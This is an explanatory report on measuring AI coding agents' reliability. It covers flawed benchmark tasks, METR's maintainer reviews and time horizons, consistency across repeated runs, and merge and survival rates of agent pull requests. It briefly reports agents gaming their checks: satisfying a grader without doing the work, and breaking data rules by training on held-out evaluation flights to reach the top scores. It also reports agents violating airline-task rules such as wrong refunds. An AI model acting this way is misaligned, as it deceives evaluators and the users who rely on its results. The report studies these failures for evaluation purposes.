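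The audit was better suited to finding tests that were too strict than ones that were too lenient. It covered only tasks that o3 sometimes failed, so it would have missed a task whose tests were so weak that o3 passed every time. SWE-bench Verified runs only the test files that the human fix touched. Brand and Denain cite research in which some changes that passed the benchmark broke other tests when the researchers ran the project's whole test suite.

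### The broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. It works in much the same way, with hidden tests and tasks from real projects. On its 731 public tasks, the best models went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark as well and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and describes four main defects:

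| Defect | What goes wrong | Likely effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests require details the task never gave, so correct changes fail | Lowers them |
| Underspecified prompt | The task leaves out a requirement that the hidden tests check | Lowers them |
| Misleading prompt | The task points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | Lowers them |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests check only part of the requested feature, so incomplete changes pass | Raises them |

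Of the four defects, low-coverage tests are the worst for a team deciding whether to trust an agent, because they count unfinished work as a success. The team may not find out until the agent is working on the team's product. The other three defects make a good agent look bad, which may lead the team to reject a useful tool.

The audit began with an automatic filter, which read the task instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed these in two ways. In one, AI agents investigated each task several times, running the tests and reading the surrounding code when needed. This helped them tell a missing requirement from one a competent engineer would have worked out. A researcher made the final decision. The total from this review was 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.

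In the human review, five software engineers examined each flagged task and formed an opinion before seeing the filter's analysis. They identified 249 broken tasks, or 34.1% of the benchmark. The human and agent reviews differed most over low-coverage tests. These were the engineers' most common complaint for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Both reviews may have undercounted broken tasks, because nobody examined the other 445 tasks as closely.

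The best model scored 80.3%, passing 587 of the 731 tasks. If the engineers were right, only 482 tasks were sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Low-coverage tests were the main defect in about 69 tasks, so they can't account for all of those passes. On the other broken tasks it passed, the model may have guessed the missing requirement or remembered the answer.

The published 80.3% is consistent with a pass rate of anywhere from 70% to 100% on the 482 sound tasks, depending on how many of the 249 broken tasks the model passed. If it passed all the broken tasks, it passed 338 of the sound ones, and if it passed only 105 broken tasks, it passed every sound one. The rise from 23.3% is harder to dismiss, since most of the defects were presumably there from the start and can't explain why later models did so much better.

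### What maintainers thought of the changes that passed

A maintainer may still reject a change that passes a sound test. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study in which four active maintainers reviewed agents' solutions to SWE-bench Verified tasks. Two work on the machine learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. The study covered 95 tasks and five models (Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5).

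The maintainers reviewed 296 changes by agents, of which 265 had passed the automatic tests and 31 had failed. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, without being told which changes came from people. They worked in GitHub, where they normally review code, and either accepted each change or asked for corrections. METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents because nobody had asked the agents to write any.

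All 47 human fixes had already been merged once, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Some of the rejections must come from disagreement between reviewers over style and similar matters. On average, the maintainers still judged the human fixes to be about 90% of the way to an acceptable change. METR didn't want to hold agents to a standard that merged human work did not always meet, so it divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68.

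If an agent passes the tests on 60 of 100 tasks and maintainers would merge 25 of its changes, the unadjusted gap is 35 points. The adjustment divides the merge rate by 0.68, which raises it to 37% and narrows the gap to 23 points. Across the five models, METR found an average gap of 34.9 points before adjustment and 24.2 points after it, with a standard error of 2.7 for the adjusted gap. Even after adjustment, maintainers would have turned down about half of the changes that passed the tests.

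The 68% comes from only 47 fixes, so the true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. METR's margin of error doesn't include this uncertainty. In the example, including it would put the adjusted gap between 14 and 29 points, which is still substantial. METR got similar results when it counted a change as successful if a maintainer considered it more than 80% of the way to acceptable.

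The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting changes that had passed:

- **Core functionality:** the change didn't properly fix the reported problem, or had bugs of its own.
- **Damage to other code:** the change fixed the problem but broke something else.
- **Code quality:** the code worked but was too long, say, or ignored the project's conventions.

Poor code quality and functional failures call for different responses. Poor code quality takes up the maintainer's time and makes later work harder, but users may never notice it. A change that passes the tests without fixing the problem is a failure that the benchmark counted as a success. The mix of these problems varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more of its passing changes to be functionally wrong. The main improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet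 4.5 was in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was much weaker than that of the Claude models.

METR's maintainers judged the 31 changes that had failed the tests, which covered 27 tasks. They thought the tests had rejected a valid change in only one of these tasks, whereas OpenAI's first audit found unfair tests in more than half of the tasks it examined. Both results can be right, because OpenAI asked whether a correct solution could fail, while METR's maintainers judged particular solutions, which may have had other faults as well. Unfair tests also seem to be concentrated in the hard tasks that OpenAI selected.

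METR cautions that each agent had only one attempt, whereas human contributors normally get comments and try again. Better instructions about a project's conventions might have prevented many of the rejections. The maintainers didn't have the automatic checks that projects usually run on a pull request, and they may have recognised some of the human fixes. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, so the 24-point gap may not hold for current agents.

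It is also unclear whether the gap was growing. The merge rate rose about 9.6 points a year less than the benchmark score, with a standard error of 5.5. The difference was no longer significant when METR included only the models that were the best when released. In scikit-learn, the trend went the other way.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a newer test, outside this benchmark, of six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two that lead the group's index of benchmark results.

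### The time horizon

A score of 80% on one benchmark can't be compared directly with 80% on a harder one. METR's "time horizon" avoids this problem by measuring a task's difficulty as the time a skilled person takes to do it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR calculates an agent's time horizon. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. The agent attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results that gives the probability of success for each task length, and the time horizon is the length at which that probability is 50%. Reviewers also check suspicious runs for cheating, since an agent can sometimes satisfy the grader without doing the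 work.

The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an agent can work alone, and agents usually finish much faster than people. METR compares its two-hour tasks with what a new hire or freelancer could do in that time, because an experienced employee already knows the project. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can do whatever an employee does in two hours.

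By METR's measurements, the best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) noted that even its enlarged task set had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do, which makes long horizons hard to measure. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gave an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

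METR has since added longer and harder tasks. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded that the abilities models need for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original results showed the time horizon doubling every four months, and the update found that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

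The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon could be as short as about 5 hours or as long as about 28.

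### Why a 50% horizon doesn't measure dependability

A team that wants to rely on an agent needs to know which tasks it can complete nearly every time, and these are much shorter than the tasks it completes half the time. The 50% threshold is used because it is convenient for measurement: the point where a model succeeds about half the time is the easiest to locate accurately. As tdo (2025) pointed out in *tdko's Shortform*, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and only 25 minutes at 80%.

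METR's curve can be written as

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's two horizons imply a β of about 0.81. The table extends its curve to higher success rates, and shows what the same curve would mean for a model with a 12-hour horizon, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6:

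| Success rate | GPT-5 | A model with a 12-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 12 hours |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 49 minutes |
| 95% | 4 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 99% | 30 seconds | 3 minutes |

Only the figures in the 50% row and GPT-5's 25 minutes are published estimates. The rest assume the curve keeps its shape, and the last row should not be taken literally. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would never reach 99%.

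The shape is doubtful for another reason. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly changed as task length rose from two minutes to 30. If that is right, a five-minute piece of a half-hour job may be hardly more likely to succeed than the whole job. It also means progress from three minutes to 30 was much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

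Agents with the same 50% success rate can also behave very differently. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and gave mixed results on the rest. A team could learn to avoid the tasks it always fails, but its results on the mixed tasks vary between attempts, which a single average doesn't show.

METR's tasks are also better defined than most work. They come with complete instructions, and most have a program that can check the result. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents completing software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, and doing significantly worse when the work required strategic judgment. The November update added some tasks that require such judgment. In one, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered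 none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

Agents' time horizons may be much shorter on real work than on tidy benchmark tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons at 80% success with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their internal use of agents. The benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough, because Naam estimated the horizons from the models' scores on other benchmarks, and staff may give agents some tasks that nobody could complete. Still, a team would be unwise to plan its work around a horizon measured on someone else's tasks.

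### What benchmarks do well

Benchmarks can provide evidence about an agent that has just changed and has no operating record yet. METR's evaluation involves about 1,000 runs, which could in theory finish in a day, but with repairs and checks the process usually takes a week or two. A developer can run such an evaluation before release, while there is still time to fix the model or hold it back, and can repeat it after every update.

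Benchmark scores are also good for comparing agents, especially when they measure the kind of work the agents will do. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch AI's overall index, but trails it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A team that chose its coding agent by the overall score would have picked the one with the weaker software results.

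But a small lead is weak evidence that one agent is better. Suppose two agents attempt the same 500 tasks and get different results on 50, with one agent solving 30 of those and the other solving the remaining 20. The first agent leads by two percentage points, but two equally good agents would be at least that far apart about 20% of the time. Chance becomes an unlikely explanation only when the split reaches about 33 to 17, a lead of 3.2 points. This calculation leaves out errors from flawed tasks and remembered answers.

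A poor result can be more informative than a good one. If an agent fails half of a set of small, clearly described bug fixes, and engineers have checked that the tests are fair, there is little reason to expect it to handle larger, vaguer tasks. If it passes them all, it is worth testing on harder tasks, but the result doesn't show that it can do them.

A team can also apply the same method to a few hundred of its own merged pull requests instead of the public tasks, restoring the code to its earlier state and giving the agent the original problem reports. The mix of tasks would then be close to the team's real work, and if the code has never been public, a model is much less likely to have seen the answers. Maintainers could read a sample of the changes that pass, which would give the team its own estimate of the gap that METR found.

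## What repeated and altered runs show

A benchmark score often comes from one attempt at each task, with one wording, so it can't show whether the agent would succeed again or if the user phrased the request differently. Testers can check this by running the same tasks several times and then changing the wording, the tools or the data.

### Two agents that both average 90%

Suppose one agent always solves the same 90 of 100 tasks and always fails the other 10. A second agent has a 90% chance of success on each task.

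The difference appears in pass^k, the expected share of tasks an agent completes successfully in all k separate attempts. Pass^5 is 90% for the first agent and 0.9⁵, or 59%, for the second.

Testers don't know an agent's true chance of success, so they estimate pass^k from its runs. If the agent succeeded in c of n runs at a task, the estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. An agent that succeeded in nine of ten runs gets 126/252, or 50%, for pass^5, because half of the possible sets of five runs include the failed one. The estimates are then averaged over all tasks.

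Rabanser and colleagues use another measure, outcome consistency. It is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the agent's success rate on a task. The value is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The first agent scores 1 and the second scores 0.8², or 0.64.

The first agent is easier to rely on because one trial shows whether it can do a particular task, while the second still has a one-in-ten chance of failing a task it has already completed 20 times.

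The second agent has an advantage if the team can tell good work from bad. Retrying each failed task once would raise its success rate to 99%, while the first agent would fail the same ten tasks again.

Outcome consistency doesn't measure how well an agent performs, since an agent that always fails also scores 1. In *SWE-NFI* (2026), a benchmark of changes that improve qualities of code other than its function, an agent built on GPT-4.1 had an improvement score of exactly 0.0 in all five runs.

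### The Princeton framework

Rabanser and colleagues, who work at Princeton, divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They took these from engineering fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Each has several measures, and higher is always better:

| Dimension | Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes | Average of (2p − 1)² |
| | Actions | Similarity between runs in the types of action and their order |
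| | Resources | How little the cost varies between successful runs |
| Robustness | Tool faults, data formats, wording | Accuracy after the change divided by normal accuracy, up to a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | Chance that a success has a higher stated confidence than a failure |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (confidence − outcome)² |
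| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks on which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity on tasks where it broke one |

An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 68% when users reword their requests therefore has a robustness of 0.85 to wording.

Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a reviewer choose which outputs to check. Its discrimination is 0.5, the same as guessing. The Brier score penalises both poor calibration and poor discrimination. Subtracted from 1 so that higher is better, the score is 0.79 for this agent and 0.97 for another with the same success rate that reports 95% confidence when it is right and 30% when it is wrong.

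For safety, a broken rule has a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and the two measures combine as

safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm score)

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because a good average could hide rare but severe failures. The safety score can also hide them, since an agent that breaks a minor rule on 4% of tasks and one that does severe damage on 1% of tasks both score 0.99. A team should therefore examine the severe cases directly.

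### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, after dropping 24 that contained errors, and 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that requires web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. For each model, they:

- ran every task five times
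- reworded each instruction in five ways, with the typos, abbreviations and asides of real users
- injected tool faults, such as timeouts and server errors, at a rate of 0.2
- renamed data fields and changed formats, for example from 14:00 to 2:00 PM
- asked the agent after each task how confident it was, from 0 to 100
- had another AI model search the records for broken rules and rate their severity.

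Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, gives the scores for each agent across both benchmarks:

| Measure | Lowest agent | Highest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to changed formats | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to reworded instructions | 0.76 | 0.96 |
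| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Compliance | 0.67 | 0.99 |

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, while overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. A less accurate agent can also score higher on reliability. One agent with 27.6% accuracy had an overall reliability of 0.76, while another with 52.8% accuracy had 0.73. Few teams would prefer the first agent, even though it is more reliable by Princeton's definition.

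Consistency improved little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. The least accurate agent had the fifth-best outcome consistency, 0.80, presumably because it failed most tasks on every run.

The first version of this measure gave a task zero whenever the five runs disagreed at all. Princeton has since corrected the formula, and four successes out of five now score 0.36. Five runs still make agents look somewhat more consistent than they are. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but with five runs per task it would average 0.2, because the results are usually more lopsided than the true odds.

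Tool faults barely affected most agents, but the test made few faults permanent. A faulty call could recover on any of three retries, with chances of 30%, 50% and 70%, so only about 2% of all calls should have failed permanently. Reworded instructions hurt performance more, especially on GAIA, where an agent that misreads a research question can search for the wrong thing. An agent that misreads an airline request has fewer ways to go wrong because it has only a few tools to choose from.

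Calibration has clearly improved in newer models, particularly Anthropic's. Discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, so models are better at estimating how often they succeed than at identifying the tasks they will fail. The most accurate agent had a discrimination of 0.54, tied for the lowest, which makes its stated confidence almost useless for deciding what to check. Nine of the 15 agents had a Brier score below 0.75, the score an agent would get by always stating 50% confidence.

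Compliance has improved too, and the newest models broke the fewest rules. Charging or refunding the wrong amount remained the most common violation. Even at 0.98 compliance, an agent breaks a rule on one task in 50, which is a lot if it handles refunds unsupervised.

Some of these results depend on the set-up. Rabanser and colleagues used one harness per benchmark and relied on an AI model to judge safety. Where they could, they set the temperature to zero to reduce randomness in the model's choice of words. They warn that this may overestimate the reliability of agents that work best at a higher setting. There were 26 airline tasks, so one task changes the accuracy by almost four percentage points. Neither benchmark involves engineering work, so the scores can't be used to choose a coding agent.

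### Whether reliability needs its own measures

Higher accuracy leaves less room for inconsistency, which gives some support to the objection that a sufficiently capable agent will be reliable anyway. At an average success rate of 90%, pass^5 can be anywhere from 59% to 90%, but at 99% it can't be lower than 95%. Rabanser and colleagues accept the objection for an agent that never fails, since it is also perfectly consistent, but reply that current agents are far from perfect accuracy and that harder benchmarks keep appearing. Higher accuracy also doesn't guarantee good calibration or prevent the remaining failures from being severe.

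Another objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool should produce different ideas each time, and an agent that tries several approaches may find a better one. Rabanser and colleagues answer that teams can drop or reweight the measures to suit their purpose. For an engineering agent, consistent outcomes are nearly always worth having. Consistent actions matter less, because a maintainer can accept different fixes for the same bug, but they matter more when the agent's commands have lasting effects.

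### Easy questions with 16 chances to fail

Newer models still have the same problem on much simpler questions. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They put each question to 18 models six times, without tools. Their strictest measure is the expected share of groups in which a model answers all four questions correctly four times each (16 correct answers).

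| Model | One attempt | Same question, four times | All four questions, four times each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |

These five models average about 97% on a single attempt and 86% on the strictest measure. Repetition accounts for little of the drop. GPT-6.2 Astra loses only 0.3 points when it has to answer the same question correctly four times, because it nearly always fails the same questions. It loses another five points when it also has to answer the other three versions of the question correctly.

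Success on one version was weak evidence of success on the next. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, and would have scored 77.4% if the four questions in each group had been unrelated. An agent that fixes one bug might not fix a very similar one, although coding may differ from these questions.

Models from different companies also tended to fail the same version of a question. In one group of four questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one but rarely missed the other three. A second model, even one from another company, may therefore miss the first one's mistake.

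Lowering a model's reasoning effort to save money can reduce consistency much more than average accuracy. At the low setting, GPT-6.2 Astra's score on a single attempt fell from 97.8% to 94.9%, while its score on the strictest measure fell from 92.4% to 74.3%.

The exam overstates how often models fail at everyday questions because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in their test panel had got wrong. Misreading images caused 73% of the wrong answers, and reading images matters less for most coding. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on a single attempt, but nobody tested whether they could answer correctly 16 times.

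### Repeated runs on coding tasks

The largest study of repeated coding runs, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), gave six agents ten attempts at each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified at each of two temperature settings, for a total of 60,000 runs. Two smaller studies ran each task three times. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on answering questions about code, writing tests and reorganising code, and *GameLogicBench* (2026) tested them on the logic of computer games.

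| Model | Tasks | Attempts counted | Average success | Solved at least once | Solved every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral 2 | Bug fixes | 5 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| DeepSWE-preview | Bug fixes | 5 | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Questions, tests, reorganising | 3 | 43.5% | not given | 29.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Questions, tests, reorganising | 3 | 41.9% | not given | 29.2% |
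| Qwen-3.8-Max | Game logic | 3 | 45.4% | 62.5% | 27.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | Game logic | 3 | 34.7% | 48.6% | 22.2% |
| Kimi-K3 | Game logic | 3 | 34.7% | 51.4% | 15.3% |

These agents fall between the two imaginary ones that average 90%. If Devstral 2 had the same chance of success on every task, it would have solved only 10% of them in all five attempts. It solved 49.1%, so many of its failures are concentrated on particular tasks. Even so, the agents' rates of solving a task every time are 23% to 56% lower than their average success rates. Stronger models have appeared since and may well be more consistent.

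GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K3 have the same average, but GLM-5.2 had more tasks that it solved in every run. The difference is only about five tasks, which could be luck.

An agent's overall benchmark score can stay steady between runs while its results on individual tasks change a lot. *ORAgentBench* (2026) tests agents on planning and scheduling problems from operations research. The pass rate of an agent using DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a standard deviation between runs of at most 6.5 points at every level of difficulty. But the agent solved 47 of the 107 tasks at least once and only 14 every time. Of the 34 hard tasks, it solved 11 at least once and only one every time.

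Repeated runs can differ even with the temperature set to zero. *WatchPoint* (2026) compared two temperature-zero runs of the same model on 980 web development tasks, and 113 of the tasks passed in one run and failed in the other. Rounding errors and server load can still change a word, and every later step then builds on that change.

Bjarnason and colleagues traced this in two runs of one model on a Django task. The runs were identical for the first 93 tokens (words or parts of words), then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". In the first run, the model looked in a single file and later inserted its code in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory, read the code more carefully and fixed the problem.

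This variation is another reason to be wary of small leads on a benchmark. For the same agent, the best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine full runs of each agent, and a one-point improvement about 36. Some benchmarks have begun to require repeated attempts. Terminal-Bench 2.1, for example, requires at least five per task for leaderboard results, according to *DeltaSelect* (2026).

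A team with a single important job wants the best result rather than an average. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) studied this by asking agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each, then scored the results on flights the agents hadn't seen.

Results varied more between identical runs than between the averages of the six combinations. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared two combinations using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Three runs were too few to choose an agent, but the team could still get a better program by keeping the best of the three.

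In ten of the 312 runs, the agent broke the rules on how it could use the data, for example by training on the flights set aside for evaluation. Those ten runs included the seven highest scores, so a team would have to reject such runs before choosing the best attempt by score.

Even the programs that followed the rules were partly tuned to one year's flights. On flights from the following year, the delivered programs kept only about a third of their improvement over the original.

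## What agents' working records and users' behaviour show

Repeated runs show how consistently an agent performs on tasks that a tester chose. Agents have now also done enough real work to leave records of it. Many of these records are public, because open-source projects on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, show which pull requests they merged. AI companies also have data on how their staff and customers use agents, including how much people let an agent do without checking.

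### 112,000 pull requests from agents and people

Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, collected 111,969 pull requests that people and five coding agents opened on GitHub between June and August 2025. They identified the agents' pull requests by traces the products leave, such as a branch name starting with "codex/" or a line crediting Claude.

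Projects merged pull requests from OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code more often than those from people, and pull requests from GitHub Copilot and Devin less often. On merge rates alone, two of the agents look like better contributors than the average person. But the agents mostly worked on different projects. GitHub users give stars to projects they like or want to follow, so the number of stars is a rough measure of how many people are paying attention:

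| Author | Pull requests | In projects with no stars | In projects with 100 stars or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 20,835 | 75.3% | 2.4% |
| Claude Code | 19,148 | 51.7% | 10.4% |
| GitHub Copilot | 18,563 | 59.6% | 9.1% |
| Google Jules | 18,468 | 75.7% | 1.4% |
| Devin | 14,045 | 64.1% | 14.3% |
| People | 20,910 | 40.5% | 25.0% |

In a project with no GitHub stars, the person who asked the agent for a change probably often merges it too. Half of the accepted Codex pull requests were merged within about 30 seconds of opening, too quickly for anyone to have read much on GitHub. The median time to merge for people's pull requests was 24 minutes, but it rose to about ten hours in the more popular projects.

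The products also differ in when they open a pull request. Copilot can open a draft by itself, while Codex opens one only after a person approves. Suppose two equally good agents each produce 100 changes, of which 60 deserve merging. The first agent opens a pull request for each change, and the project merges 60%. The second agent's user reviews the changes in a chat window and discards 30 of the bad ones before anything reaches GitHub. The project then merges 60 of the remaining 70, or 86%.

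This kind of screening could explain much of Codex's lead. The mix of projects probably explains less, because Codex's merge rate was about the same in popular and obscure projects. Copilot, which does more of its work publicly, had a merge rate about 27 percentage points lower than people's in the more popular projects, although its merges there took about as long.

Popescu and colleagues review an earlier study in which Li, Zhang and Hassan examined 7,122 pull requests in projects with more than 500 stars, where outside review is more likely. The projects accepted agents' pull requests less often than people's, especially for new features and bug fixes. One developer in the study submitted 164 pull requests by agents in three days, after submitting 176 without agents in three years, and few maintainers could review the agents' pull requests as closely as the earlier ones.

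### What a merge proves and what later changes add

A merge shows that someone with authority over a project accepted the change. If that person read the code properly, this is stronger evidence than a passed test, since METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed. But neither a merge nor a rejection shows whether the code works. In another study that Popescu and colleagues describe, Watanabe and colleagues examined 567 pull requests by Claude Code and found that most rejections had more to do with the project's circumstances than with flaws in the code.

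Human editing also complicates merge rates. In Watanabe's sample, projects merged nearly 55% of the pull requests without revision and merged others after somebody had revised them. A merge rate counts both as successes, although a repair should count against the agent, as a safety driver's takeover counts against a self-driving car.

Later changes to merged code can show some of what the merge itself does not. Popescu and colleagues tracked 1,560 commits (saved sets of changes) from merged pull requests for each agent and for people, over three days, one week and three weeks. After three days, nearly half of the human commits still had every line they had added. The share was lower for every agent than for people at every interval. Agents' commits also had more churn, the share of changed lines that later commits add or rework. Churn was mostly between 0 and 0.4 for human commits, but between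 0.8 and 1 for many of Claude Code's.

The differences in survival are statistically clear but small. Popescu and colleagues measured them with Cliff's delta, which is zero when two groups do equally well, and found values from −0.05 to −0.14. At −0.14, in random pairs of one agent commit and one human commit, the human code would survive better 14 percentage points more often than it would survive worse. The differences in churn and deletion were also small, though the largest reached 0.29.

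A rewrite may fix a bug, but it may also add a feature or tidy a document, so it isn't always a sign of bad code. The median pull request from Claude Code changed 376 lines, compared with about 60 for people, and almost half of Claude Code's pull requests included edits to Markdown files, which projects mostly use for documentation. New projects also change quickly, whoever writes the code. Popescu and colleagues balanced their sample by popularity but couldn't give people and agents the same tasks. They also followed the agent's first commit, made before any review, so some of the rewriting may be corrections a reviewer requested before the merge.

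Survival also does not prove that code is good. Code that nobody runs can go unchanged for years, and three weeks is too short to expose a bug that appears only at the end of the financial year. A team with its own records can judge an agent's code better by noting why each rewrite happened. It can then count a change against the agent if somebody had to undo it because it broke the product, but not if somebody extended it because customers liked it.

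The data are also old for this kind of product, since they describe the agents of summer 2025 and their early users. The companies were changing the agents even while Popescu and colleagues collected the data, and Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with active agents has more than doubled since late 2025.

### OpenAI's record of its own agents

A company can see more of the work than GitHub shows, including tasks the agent gave up on. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the coding agents that its own researchers use. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person and estimated how many the agents completed without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these results:

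| Task length for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Extending the October trend to shorter tasks puts the 50% point for OpenAI's agents at a little over two hours. That is far below the 12-hour horizon estimated for Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's tidier tasks, even though OpenAI's agents are newer.

Success rates varied even more between kinds of work. From 1 August to 18 October, the agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. A manager who had seen the agents only on monitoring would expect about 21 of the next 100 tasks to need help or fail. If those tasks involved writing code to run and serve models, the number would be about 75.

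In a mix of 80% monitoring and 20% serving code, the agents would complete 68% of tasks unaided. With the proportions reversed, they would complete 36%. A team's success rate could therefore nearly double without any improvement in the agents, if the team gave them more of the tasks they already do well. OpenAI warns that its own figures have this problem, because its researchers may have changed what they handed over between March and October. The doubling from 23% to 46% is probably due largely to better agents, but it doesn't measure how much they improved.

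Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the agents as failing 75% of the serving work, but some of those tasks may have succeeded after a person stepped in. In *OpenAI同日发布两份文件*, a Chinese news report on figures that OpenAI released in September, 吕 (2026) writes that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded over the previous half year had needed at least one human intervention. A record that credited the agents with all of these successes would therefore have shown more than double their unaided success rate.

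OpenAI has also described a system in which Codex agents investigate slowdowns in ChatGPT. In just over three months they carried out more than 1,700 investigations. The counts in Rupture Brief Tech's *OpenAI Says Its Codex Agents Found the Cause of More Than 600* (2026) shrink at each stage:

| Stage | Approximate number | Share of investigations |
|---|---|---|
| Agents investigated a slowdown | 1,700 | 100% |
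| Agents found the cause | 600 | 35% |
| The case led to a proposed fix | 400 | 24% |
| OpenAI shipped a fix that matched or drew on an agent's suggestion | 50 | 3% |
| OpenAI shipped the agent's pull request exactly as written | 15 | 0.9% |

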